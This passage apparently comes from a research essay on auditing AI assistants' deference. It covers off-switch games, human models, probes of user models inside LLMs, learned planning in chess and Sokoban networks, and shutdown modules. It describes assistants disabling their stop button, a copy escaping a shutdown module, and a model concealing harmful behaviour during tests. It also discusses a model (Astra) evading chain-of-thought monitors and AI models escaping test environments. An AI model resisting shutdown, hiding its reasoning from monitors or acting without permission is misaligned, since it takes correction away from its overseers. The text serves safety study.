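Separate error rates for good and bad actions matter because two users with similar overall accuracy can call for different decisions. The earlier action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. One user might have stopped reading the requests and approve 95% of them, good or bad, while another blocks every bad action but also half of the good ones. They are right 68% and 65% of the time, respectively. Waiting for the careless user prevents 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.3 of harm on average but loses 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35 of benefit, so the assistant acts without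 her. Waiting for the nervous user prevents 6 of harm and loses 3.5 of benefit, so the assistant waits. An assistant that asks about everything may teach people to click "allow" without reading, and by this calculation it would then stop asking them.

If the human model is explicit, an auditor can prove that the assistant will defer in certain cases before anyone uses it. Suppose developers constrain the model so that $r^+$ and $r^-$ are both at least 0.6, and the average loss is always at least twice the average gain. The inequality then guarantees that the assistant will wait or switch itself off, rather than act without permission, whenever it gives harm a probability above 25%. This holds for beliefs of any shape, including beliefs about untested requests.

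But if real users catch only 5% of bad actions, an assistant with this limit will still wait for their approval, and they will approve most of the harmful ones.

### A ceiling on what one action can teach

An assistant can also ignore a person who makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a small block-building task. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks. The human places the next block, the robot places the last one, and neither can remove any. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

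The robot uses the standard human model, in which she builds as if she were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so the model gives each a probability of one half. If $b$ is the robot's prior for the wide shape and she places a block at the side, its new belief is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

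With a prior of 0.25, the belief rises to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. That is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

This happens whenever the prior for the wide shape is below one third. The problem comes from assuming that the human ignores the robot while it is trying to learn from her. The formula already treats her as perfectly rational, so more confidence in her competence wouldn't raise the ceiling. A prior of 0.25 may even be correct, if a quarter of users want the wide shape.

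The remedy is to model her as someone who chooses her actions partly to inform the robot, as in the toy kitchen where waiting meant "soup". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this model in steps:

1. Start with a robot that interprets her actions as those of a lone builder, and that sometimes picks the worse response.
2. Work out what a human who expects such a robot would do. If she wants the tall shape, placing a block on top makes the robot certain of it, while placing one at the side leaves the robot unsure and more likely to err. With a prior of 0.25 and the paper's usual noise setting, their formulas give an average reward of 1.76 for the top and 1.20 for the side.
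3. A fully rational human who wants the tall shape therefore always chooses the top, and one who wants the wide shape still chooses the side.
4. A robot that expects this human treats a block at the side as proof that she wants the wide shape. Its belief goes to 1 from any prior above zero.

The signal costs her nothing, because the tall shape comes out the same in either order.

The weakness is in step 3, since a real person might not think about the robot at all. If she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, the robot will be certain that she wants the wide one and will finish it. With a correct prior of 0.25, the share of games that end with the right shape works out as follows (the calculation is not in the paper):

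| Robot's human model | She starts at random when either block works | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| She builds as if alone | 75% | 75% |
| She signals | 62.5% | 100% |

Here, a robot does better by assuming that people signal if more than a third of them do. The assumption also makes the robot more confident when it is wrong, and if it is certain, it has no reason to ask.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the objection that such robots depend more on correct assumptions about people. They reply that the model makes the robot respond more to what people do, even if the model is inaccurate. This is a good point about control, because a user who has learned the convention can get either shape from the signalling robot, while nothing she learns will help with the other robot if the prior is low. But they test the idea only by calculation, so the paper offers no evidence about how quickly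 people would learn the convention.

An auditor can use an explicit human model to check both the ceiling and its removal. The paper includes an algorithm that takes a situation and a prior and reports whether every goal has an action of its own that signals it without any loss. The number of evaluations grows with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. Four recipes and fifty actions on each side require about 10,000 evaluations, which a computer finishes at once, but the check is impossible for the $10^{400}$ houses in the Minecraft game.

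### Eight models of a Minecraft player

A formula for a rational or nearly rational human is easy to analyse, but to be useful it has to resemble how real people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models before choosing one for training AssistanceZero. They measured how well each model predicted what five people did in the 18 recorded building sessions, half of them solo and half with a human assistant.

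Their measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's action. Lower values are better. They also let each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its speed with real people's.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
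| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation of solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation of assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation of all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation of solo sessions, plus search | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| Imitation of assisted sessions, plus search | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| Imitation of all sessions, plus search | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
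| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates the textbook model of a noisily rational human, predicted people's actions worst. Its cross-entropy was 12.23, which means, assuming natural logarithms, that it typically assigned a probability of about five in a million to the action a person took. Guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 possible actions would have done better, with a cross-entropy of 9.9. The best imitation model typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the person's action.

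The imitation models, by contrast, had built only 58% to 71% of the house after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. This is probably because small errors lead a model into situations its training data doesn't cover. The combined models use Monte Carlo tree search to find actions that advance the house and an imitation network to keep the search close to what people do. They predicted people's actions slightly less well than imitation alone but built almost as fast as people.

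Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the others. The combined models generally produced the best assistants, even though the model that imitated all sessions had predicted people more accurately, so choosing a human model by prediction accuracy alone would have led to a worse assistant.

The human model that is easiest to audit did badly, as the bitter lesson predicts for hand-written content. An auditor could still prove valid theorems about an assistant that uses the PPO model, but they would describe a person who builds 79% of a house in three minutes, when real people build 25%. In the model that worked best, an explicit search pursues a known blueprint, and a hard-to-read network supplies the person's habits. An auditor can tell from the design that the modelled person always wants the house in the blueprint, but would have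 to run the model and count to learn how often that person places a block by accident.

### People who are still finding out what they want

All eight models assume that the person knows her goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its game has four slot machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated human asks for a machine and the robot decides which one to play. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests.

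A human who is still learning her own preferences may make early requests that are poor evidence of what she will like. Suppose a newcomer to a café has had one good cup of tea and one bad coffee, and orders tea. A robot that assumes she knows her own taste will keep bringing tea, and she may never find out that the coffee is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that if the human always asks for whatever has turned out best so far, and the robot chooses whatever she has asked for most often, the two can settle on the worse option forever. A robot that accounts for her learning can bring coffee a few more times before drawing conclusions.

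They trained a robot for each of six kinds of human, five who learn in different ways and one who already knows her preferences but occasionally makes mistakes. Then they tested each robot with all six kinds. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with having no robot.

| Actual human | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she mostly repeats the best so far | Robot assumes she knows her preferences |
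|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal learner) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Knows her preferences | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that assumed they knew their preferences than with no robot. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help even when the robot had the right model of her, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. The learner who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss plays badly alone but is the easiest to help, because her next request always shows whether the last machine gave a reward.

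The middle column is encouraging for developers who don't know what kind of user they will get, because assuming one simple kind of learner helped every simulated human except the near-optimal one. A human model may therefore be worth choosing for how well the assistant performs when the model is wrong. But the six simulated humans are short programs, and nobody knows whether any of them resembles a person choosing what she wants from an assistant. The test also doesn't favour factored designs, since developers could run it on an end-to-end assistant with the same simulated humans.

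### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the basic off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters to the decision. Real assistants often know things that their users don't, such as the contents of a file they have just read. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study the case where each side has private information, the human is rational, and both want the same outcome. Even then, the best joint plan can involve the assistant acting without asking. They also find that giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less.

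In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the code is type A or type B, and the human knows which of three operating system versions she has. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She says no if it is 1, because running the code is then bad on average, and yes if it is 2. The assistant does best by asking every time, which gives an average payoff of 1.

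Now suppose she can see the whole version number. On version 1.1 the code does slightly more good than harm on average, so she would say yes if the assistant always asked. This extra information improves her answers about type B code. But because she doesn't know which type she has, it makes her answers about type A worse. She would allow type A on version 1.1, where it does harm, and still refuse it on 1.0, where it works. The best plan is now for the assistant to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

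The user is better off on average, so the loss of deference matters only if the payoffs leave out something she cares about. Garber and colleagues argue that they often will, because people's preferences are hard to express as one payoff function. If wrong payoffs lead the assistant to skip the question, she also loses that chance to notice the error.

In this example, it is better for the assistant to tell her the type of code when it asks. She can then refuse in exactly the two harmful cases, and the average payoff is 10/6, or about 1.67. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, some optimal plan has it defer every time. This result fails when communication is limited, as it is when an assistant has read a thousand documents and must report to a busy person. They also construct a game in which letting the assistant send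 more messages makes it defer less.

An auditor therefore needs a human model that includes what the person knows as well as how often she errs. With six combinations, the auditor can list the cases in which the assistant will act alone. The analysis covers a single round in which asking carries no penalty and both sides agree on the probabilities, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

### The user inside a language model

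An end-to-end assistant has no component labelled "human model", but training on human conversation may produce something that partly serves as one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a stated age, gender, education or social class. After each conversation they added a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is", recorded the network's internal activity, and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the attribute from that activity. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

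The researchers then edited the representation by adding a vector to the network's activity in ten layers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. GPT-4 compared the answers and matched them to the intended users in 93% to 100% of cases. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried a dashboard that displayed the readings beside the chat. They could pin an attribute and see the answer change. As a conversation went on, the readings became more accurate for men but barely improved for women.

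Later work has made the reading more compact and the interpretation more doubtful. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses the information into a single user vector for each of three newer open models, and reads 13 attributes from it almost as well as from the full internal activity. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's accuracy means little without a floor, the accuracy that someone could reach from simple features of the input. The useful quantity is

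$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where the ceiling is the best possible score from the whole input. Garg, an independent researcher, went back to the dashboard study's attributes and found that the wording of the conversations alone predicted them with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98. If a user mentions her husband and her pregnancy, a word counter can guess her gender, so a probe that also guesses it hasn't shown that the network worked anything out. Garg's result doesn't show that the network lacks a user model, only that these accuracies can't establish one.

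The four tests of inspectability give a mixed verdict.

A person can read a few broad attributes from a model of the human, though Garg raises doubts about where that information comes from. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studied a recommender that works from written user profiles. It found that the profiles formed neat groups in the model's internal activity, but the groups followed the wording of the profiles rather than people's tastes. A probe for taste was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 53.0% of the time.

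The edits changed the answers, which is stronger evidence that the network can use this information than probe accuracy is. It doesn't prove that ordinary answers rely on it to the same extent. In the dashboard study, the directions that read an attribute best weren't the ones that changed behaviour best. For age, the reading probe was 98% accurate and its edits worked 90% of the time, while a separately trained control probe was 96% accurate and its edits always worked. A display based on one direction may therefore be a poor guide to the other's effect.

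The network can bypass a pinned attribute because it still has access to the user's words. If a user pins her age as "adolescent" but has mentioned her grandchildren, later layers can still use that mention.

**Editing.** The edits usually changed the answers as intended, but sometimes they changed other things too. When Chen and colleagues asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's social class to low, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights. Someone making that edit might have expected cheaper suggestions instead. The edits can also be large. For two of its three models, the user-vector study tested additions of up to about twice the average size of the activity they were added to.

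Even a user model that passed all four tests would leave out most of what the off-switch calculation needs, which is how likely the user is to be right when she says "stop". These studies looked for traits such as age and education, and none of them looked for that likelihood.

An auditor could try to estimate from behaviour how often an assistant assumes people err. She could offer it actions with clear stakes, vary how likely they are to be good, and find when it stops asking. Suppose a good outcome is worth +10 and a bad one −20, and the assistant stops asking once the chance of a good outcome reaches 95%. By the five-statistics inequality, it then behaves as if people err about 10% of the time, assuming equal error rates for good and bad actions. Repeating the test with users who seem tired, expert or very young would show whether it defers less to some of them. Developers could use the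 results to check whether their assistant already treats some people's objections as mistakes, though the estimate wouldn't reveal how the network arrives at its behaviour and might not hold for kinds of request outside the test.

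## Planners, and plans inside trained networks

An assistant's beliefs about goals and people matter only when they lead to action. If the planner in a factored assistant saves its work, an auditor can look up which futures it examined, the value it gave each, and why it rejected some of them.

### Auditing a search tree

Take the assistant that prepares to delete a user's old drafts, and give it the numbers from the off-switch game. Deleting is worth +10 if she wants the drafts gone (70%) and −20 if she wants to keep them (30%), and she uses the stop button correctly 80% of the time. The deletion takes effect only after a minute, so a working button can prevent all of it. The assistant can start with the button working, disable the button first, or do nothing. A planner that follows every branch would leave this record:

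| First step | What she wants | What she does | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, button working | Drafts deleted | Lets it finish | 56% | +10 |
| Start, button working | Drafts deleted | Stops it by mistake | 14% | 0 |
| Start, button working | Drafts kept | Stops it | 24% | 0 |
| Start, button working | Drafts kept | Fails to stop it | 6% | −20 |
| Disable button, then start | Drafts deleted | Can't stop it | 70% | +10 |
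| Disable button, then start | Drafts kept | Can't stop it | 30% | −20 |
| Do nothing | Either | Nothing | 100% | 0 |

On average, starting with a working button is worth 4.4, disabling it is worth 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. An auditor can see that the planner considered disabling the button and scored it 3.4 points lower than leaving it working. She can also see why. Disabling the button would prevent mistaken stops, which lower the average value by 1.4, but it would also prevent correct stops, which raise it by 4.8.

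The auditor can then change a number and run the planner again. If she sets the user's error rate to one half, a working button is worth only 0.5, and the planner disables it. She learns this before any real user has made that many mistakes.

Most tasks have too many branches to list, so planners such as Monte Carlo tree search examine only some of them, guided by a policy network's suggestions and a value network's estimates. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, plays the move its search visited most often.

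Suppose a policy network gives the three options above probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, in the order of the table. Using AssistanceZero's selection formula with $c = 10$, and assuming that every simulation returns the averages above, 100 simulations would visit the options about 93, 2 and 5 times. If the network gave disabling the button a probability of 1% instead, the search would need roughly 2,000 simulations to try it even once. When that option is missing from the record, the search may only have been too short, so an auditor should make the planner evaluate it directly.

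### When a network supplies the values

The table explains the decision because every value comes from a stated goal and a stated probability. Suppose instead that a value network evaluates the situation after each first step and outputs 4.4, 1 and 0. The planner makes the same choice. The auditor can still see that the planner evaluated the switch and rejected it, but the reason for rejecting it is now inside the network.

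A network that scores an assistant's plans may give low values to plans that disable the button people use to correct it. The network may have learned that people's corrections prevent harm. Or the button may always have been several steps away during training, so the network learned to give low values to any plan that involved a detour. An assistant with the second kind of network might disable a button within reach, but the two networks could produce identical records until the assistant encountered such a button.

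An auditor could watch how the scores change as she moves the button closer, raises the stakes and varies the user's error rate. This is still behavioural testing and has the same weakness on unfamiliar cases, but it is more efficient than watching only the assistant's actions. If the score advantage of leaving the button alone shrinks from 3.4 to 0.2 as the button gets closer, she is warned while the assistant is still making the right choice. With a planner like MuZero, which searches through unnamed internal states, she might not be able to tell which futures involve the button.

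### Chess without search

A readable search is useful only if developers keep it. After training, AssistanceZero performed as well without its search, and DeepSeek abandoned tree search when it trained its reasoning model. Chess is a more demanding test of whether programs can do without search, because search has been central to the strongest chess programs for decades.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate the results of chess search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. At 50 milliseconds each, computing them one at a time would take about 24 years. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models,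 to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program uses a trained network to rate every legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without examining the opponent's replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs:

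| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
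| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, so by the standard rating formula it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Larger networks did better, but Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scaling would close the gap.

Search was also still used to produce all the training data and to help the network finish won games. The network receives only the current position, so it has no record of which plan it was following and may alternate between two winning plans without completing either. So when the network rated each of its five best moves more than 99% likely to win, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played Stockfish's top move.

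Later networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a transformer around the geometry of the board, with one input unit for each square. With a single pass per move, it reached 2374 on a scale where the older network is rated 2299, and it needed about 1/56 of the computation. It reached 2466 when it instead evaluated the position after every legal move.

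Better networks also help programs that search. The same design added over 100 points to Leela's full engine, which then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network whose rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. In *CHSM8* (2026), a different model gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long to move. Ratings from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that one searchless network's rating differs by about 600 points depending on whether it plays people or engines.

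The strongest chess programs still use search because their developers want every rating point and the rules give the exact result of each move. Assistants have no such rules for predicting people, so their developers have less to lose by dropping search.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Removing the explicit planner doesn't necessarily remove planning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network, which carries its internal activity from one step to the next, that learned to play Sokoban through reinforcement learning alone, with no model of the game and no search procedure. Networks of this type outperform the search-based MuZero at Sokoban, so explicit search isn't the stronger design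 here.

The network holds 32 numbers per layer for each square of the 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from those numbers whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, which suggests that the network had worked out its future moves and not just stored the position.

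The readings, when drawn as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandons a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately.

They then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To represent a square as having class $k$, such as "never step here" or "go down", they added the probe's vector for that class to the square's activity:

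$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size, over 200 levels of each type.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
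|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random vectors varied widely between runs, but the difference is large in most rows. People can read these plans and edit them to change behaviour in the predicted way, which the concept probes and user-model probes did not reliably allow. About one in five box edits still failed in the best layer.

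*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network plans. Certain channels store future pushes, one direction per channel, and the connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position. This lets the network extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles introduce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

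Both studies had the advantage of a game in which a plan can be drawn as arrows on a grid, and the network happened to store the plan in nearly that form. Nobody has a comparable way to represent a plan to persuade a user or to finish a week of programming.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for plans in Leela's policy network with the external search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has little reason to give up the knight.

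The researchers tested whether the network foresees it by changing a small detail of the board and copying the internal activity for one square from the altered position into the original. If the network uses information stored for that square, the correct first move becomes less likely. Copying the activity for the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most important lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

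They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to lower a 50% probability to below 18%. A probe could read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy.

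These puzzles favour look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network processes several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, though this behaviour varies greatly between positions.

A network can find a plan and then not follow it. Sandmann and colleagues decoded the move that the same network would choose after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which it chose the winning move partway through but ended with a different one. The network was still looking ahead in these positions, since it represented the winning continuation and that representation influenced the output. But the last layers favoured safer, quieter moves, and nearly nine in ten of these puzzles required a sacrifice.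 When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of these puzzles. A planner that explicitly compared those two estimates would have chosen the correct move in those cases. This is a good reason to make a system compare outcomes explicitly, even when a network supplies the values. Otherwise, a learned tendency to pick certain actions can override the network's value estimates.

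Working out why a network preferred a move is also much slower than reading a search record. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced the main parts of a newer Leela network with approximations made of more readable features. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, which a search looking one move ahead would have recorded, but the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this preference to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around one pawn.

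### Words inside a language model

Language models seem to plan too, but only over short distances. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it to produce the word. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded on tasks like this. Even the large models kept track of rhymes but didn't choose the earlier words in a line to lead up to the rhyming word.

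In July 2026, Anthropic published a broader method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens, finds words that a model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which measures how a small change in the layer's activity $h$ at one point in the text affects the final layer there and at later points. They average this over 1,000 prompts, because they want to know what the activity generally disposes the model to say, and not only what it does in one context. Multiplying the current activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

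When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model that had learned to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". Suppressing all these representations left the model able to write fluently, but it struggled with complex reasoning. Removing only those that marked a situation as a test sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had concealed.

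This is evidence that models track their progress and hold unwritten intentions that influence what they do. But a ranked list of words contains much less than a planner's record, because it doesn't include the order of steps, outcomes or values. If "disable" and "switch" both ranked highly, the model might be planning to disable the switch or recalling that it mustn't. The list also covers mainly concepts that fit in a single token, and most of the model's internal features lie outside the space the lens reads. An auditor could treat an alarming word as a reason to investigate, but a list without alarming words wouldn't show that there is no plan.

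### Written reasoning as a plan

Most current assistants can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the closest thing they have to a search record. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained language models for two kinds of planning. In external planning, a search procedure outside the model explores possible moves. In internal planning, the model writes out the possibilities itself. Written reasoning can include anything the model can put into words, but nothing forces the answer to follow from it.

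Whether a language model uses the steps it writes down to reach its answer depends partly on the task. The model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. Multiplying two long numbers may take more sequential steps than fit into that computation, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Changing a digit in one of those results should then change the answer.

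If someone asks whether a folder is safe to delete, the model may be able to settle on an answer before writing anything. The reasons it then gives could be accurate, or they could plausibly defend an answer it chose on other grounds. As with messages between model calls, a developer can check by editing the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or reversing its argument. If the answer rarely changes, the reasoning fails the dependence test.

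The text a model writes while doing a task can leave out the decision that matters, even if the model needs that text to do the task. For example, a model might need to write out forty steps to move a company's database, but decide not to ask the user first without writing anything about it. This makes deference harder to inspect. In the off-switch game, deciding whether to defer requires comparing only three averages, which a capable network could easily do without writing them down.

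OpenAI's reports on its newest model suggest that written reasoning is becoming less dependable as a record. The *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning, "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the change a "substantial decrease".

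OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and takes this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is consistent with deciding whether to delete a folder needing less reasoning than multiplying long numbers, but it isn't very reassuring if deciding to bypass the user also needs little reasoning.

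OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This may well be a real improvement, but a model that puts less incriminating information in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags from any monitor that relies on that reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond examining written reasoning.

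Architecture could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly. The extra passes let a model compute more before it writes anything, so it may need written steps for fewer tasks. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

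### Should developers keep the planner explicit?

Inspecting the planner first is a poor way to understand why an assistant defers. If the goals, their probabilities and the model of the human are readable, an auditor can calculate for herself the value of disabling the switch, as in the table of drafts. If those parts are hidden in a network and she has only the planner's record, she knows that leaving the switch alone scored higher, but not whether it will do so next time.

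Explicit search is also harder to justify on performance alone. It still gives better results in chess, but the Sokoban network plans without it. If a developer keeps a search so that auditors can inspect it, the decision may already be settled in the policy network, with the search mostly producing the same result.

The case for requiring an explicit comparison is stronger if it applies only before a few dangerous actions. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions a day, each needing one pass through its network. Running 100 simulations before every action would multiply the computation by 100, but running them only before the ten riskiest would roughly double it. The comparison would record that the assistant had considered asking first. It could also correct some choices in which habit overrides a good evaluation, as it would have done in the forgotten chess puzzles. The system would still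 need a way to recognise the ten risky actions, and an assistant could reach the same result as a risky action through steps that each looked harmless.

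## Keeping one small component verified

Adding an explicit comparison before dangerous actions still leaves a large network that nobody can read. Some researchers accept this and want one part that people can trust whatever the rest has learned. Ryan Carey proposes a piece of shutdown code, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi a strict ranking of the assistant's values, and deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio a separate system that predicts harm.

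### Carey's shutdown module

People press a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed. If the button works only when the prior, the reward formula and the list of actions are all correct, it will fail in the situations it is for. After showing how one sign error can make a robot ignore a stop order, Carey therefore suggests a small module that watches for shutdown commands, with code simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. He sets three requirements, which should hold even if much of the rest is wrong:

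1. The module can override any action the system chooses.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

Engineers have to trust the module and its connection to whatever carries out the assistant's actions. The goals, the human model and the planner can all be learned and can contain mistakes.

Verifying the module addresses only the first requirement, because the other two are about the incentives of the unverified system. Carey's games showed that a faulty robot may avoid the switch, and that rewarding it for shutting down isn't a reliable fix.

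As another fix, Carey considers continually adjusting the reward so that the robot is always exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. The robot would then have no preferred action, so its behaviour would be undefined. Designers could break the tie in favour of the human, but the robot would then defer to her whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unresolved.

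The same games also cover an assistant that builds a helper without the module. If an assistant started a copy of itself on another server, the module would shut down the original, as proved, but the copy would keep running.

Carey thinks a system that meets all three requirements is feasible, but he doesn't build one. Engineers could try to meet the second requirement by putting the module out of the assistant's reach, for example on a separate computer that controls the assistant's power and network access. They would then depend on computer security instead of the assistant's incentives. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* points out that AI models have already escaped their test environments and hacked into other organisations.

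### Five values in strict order

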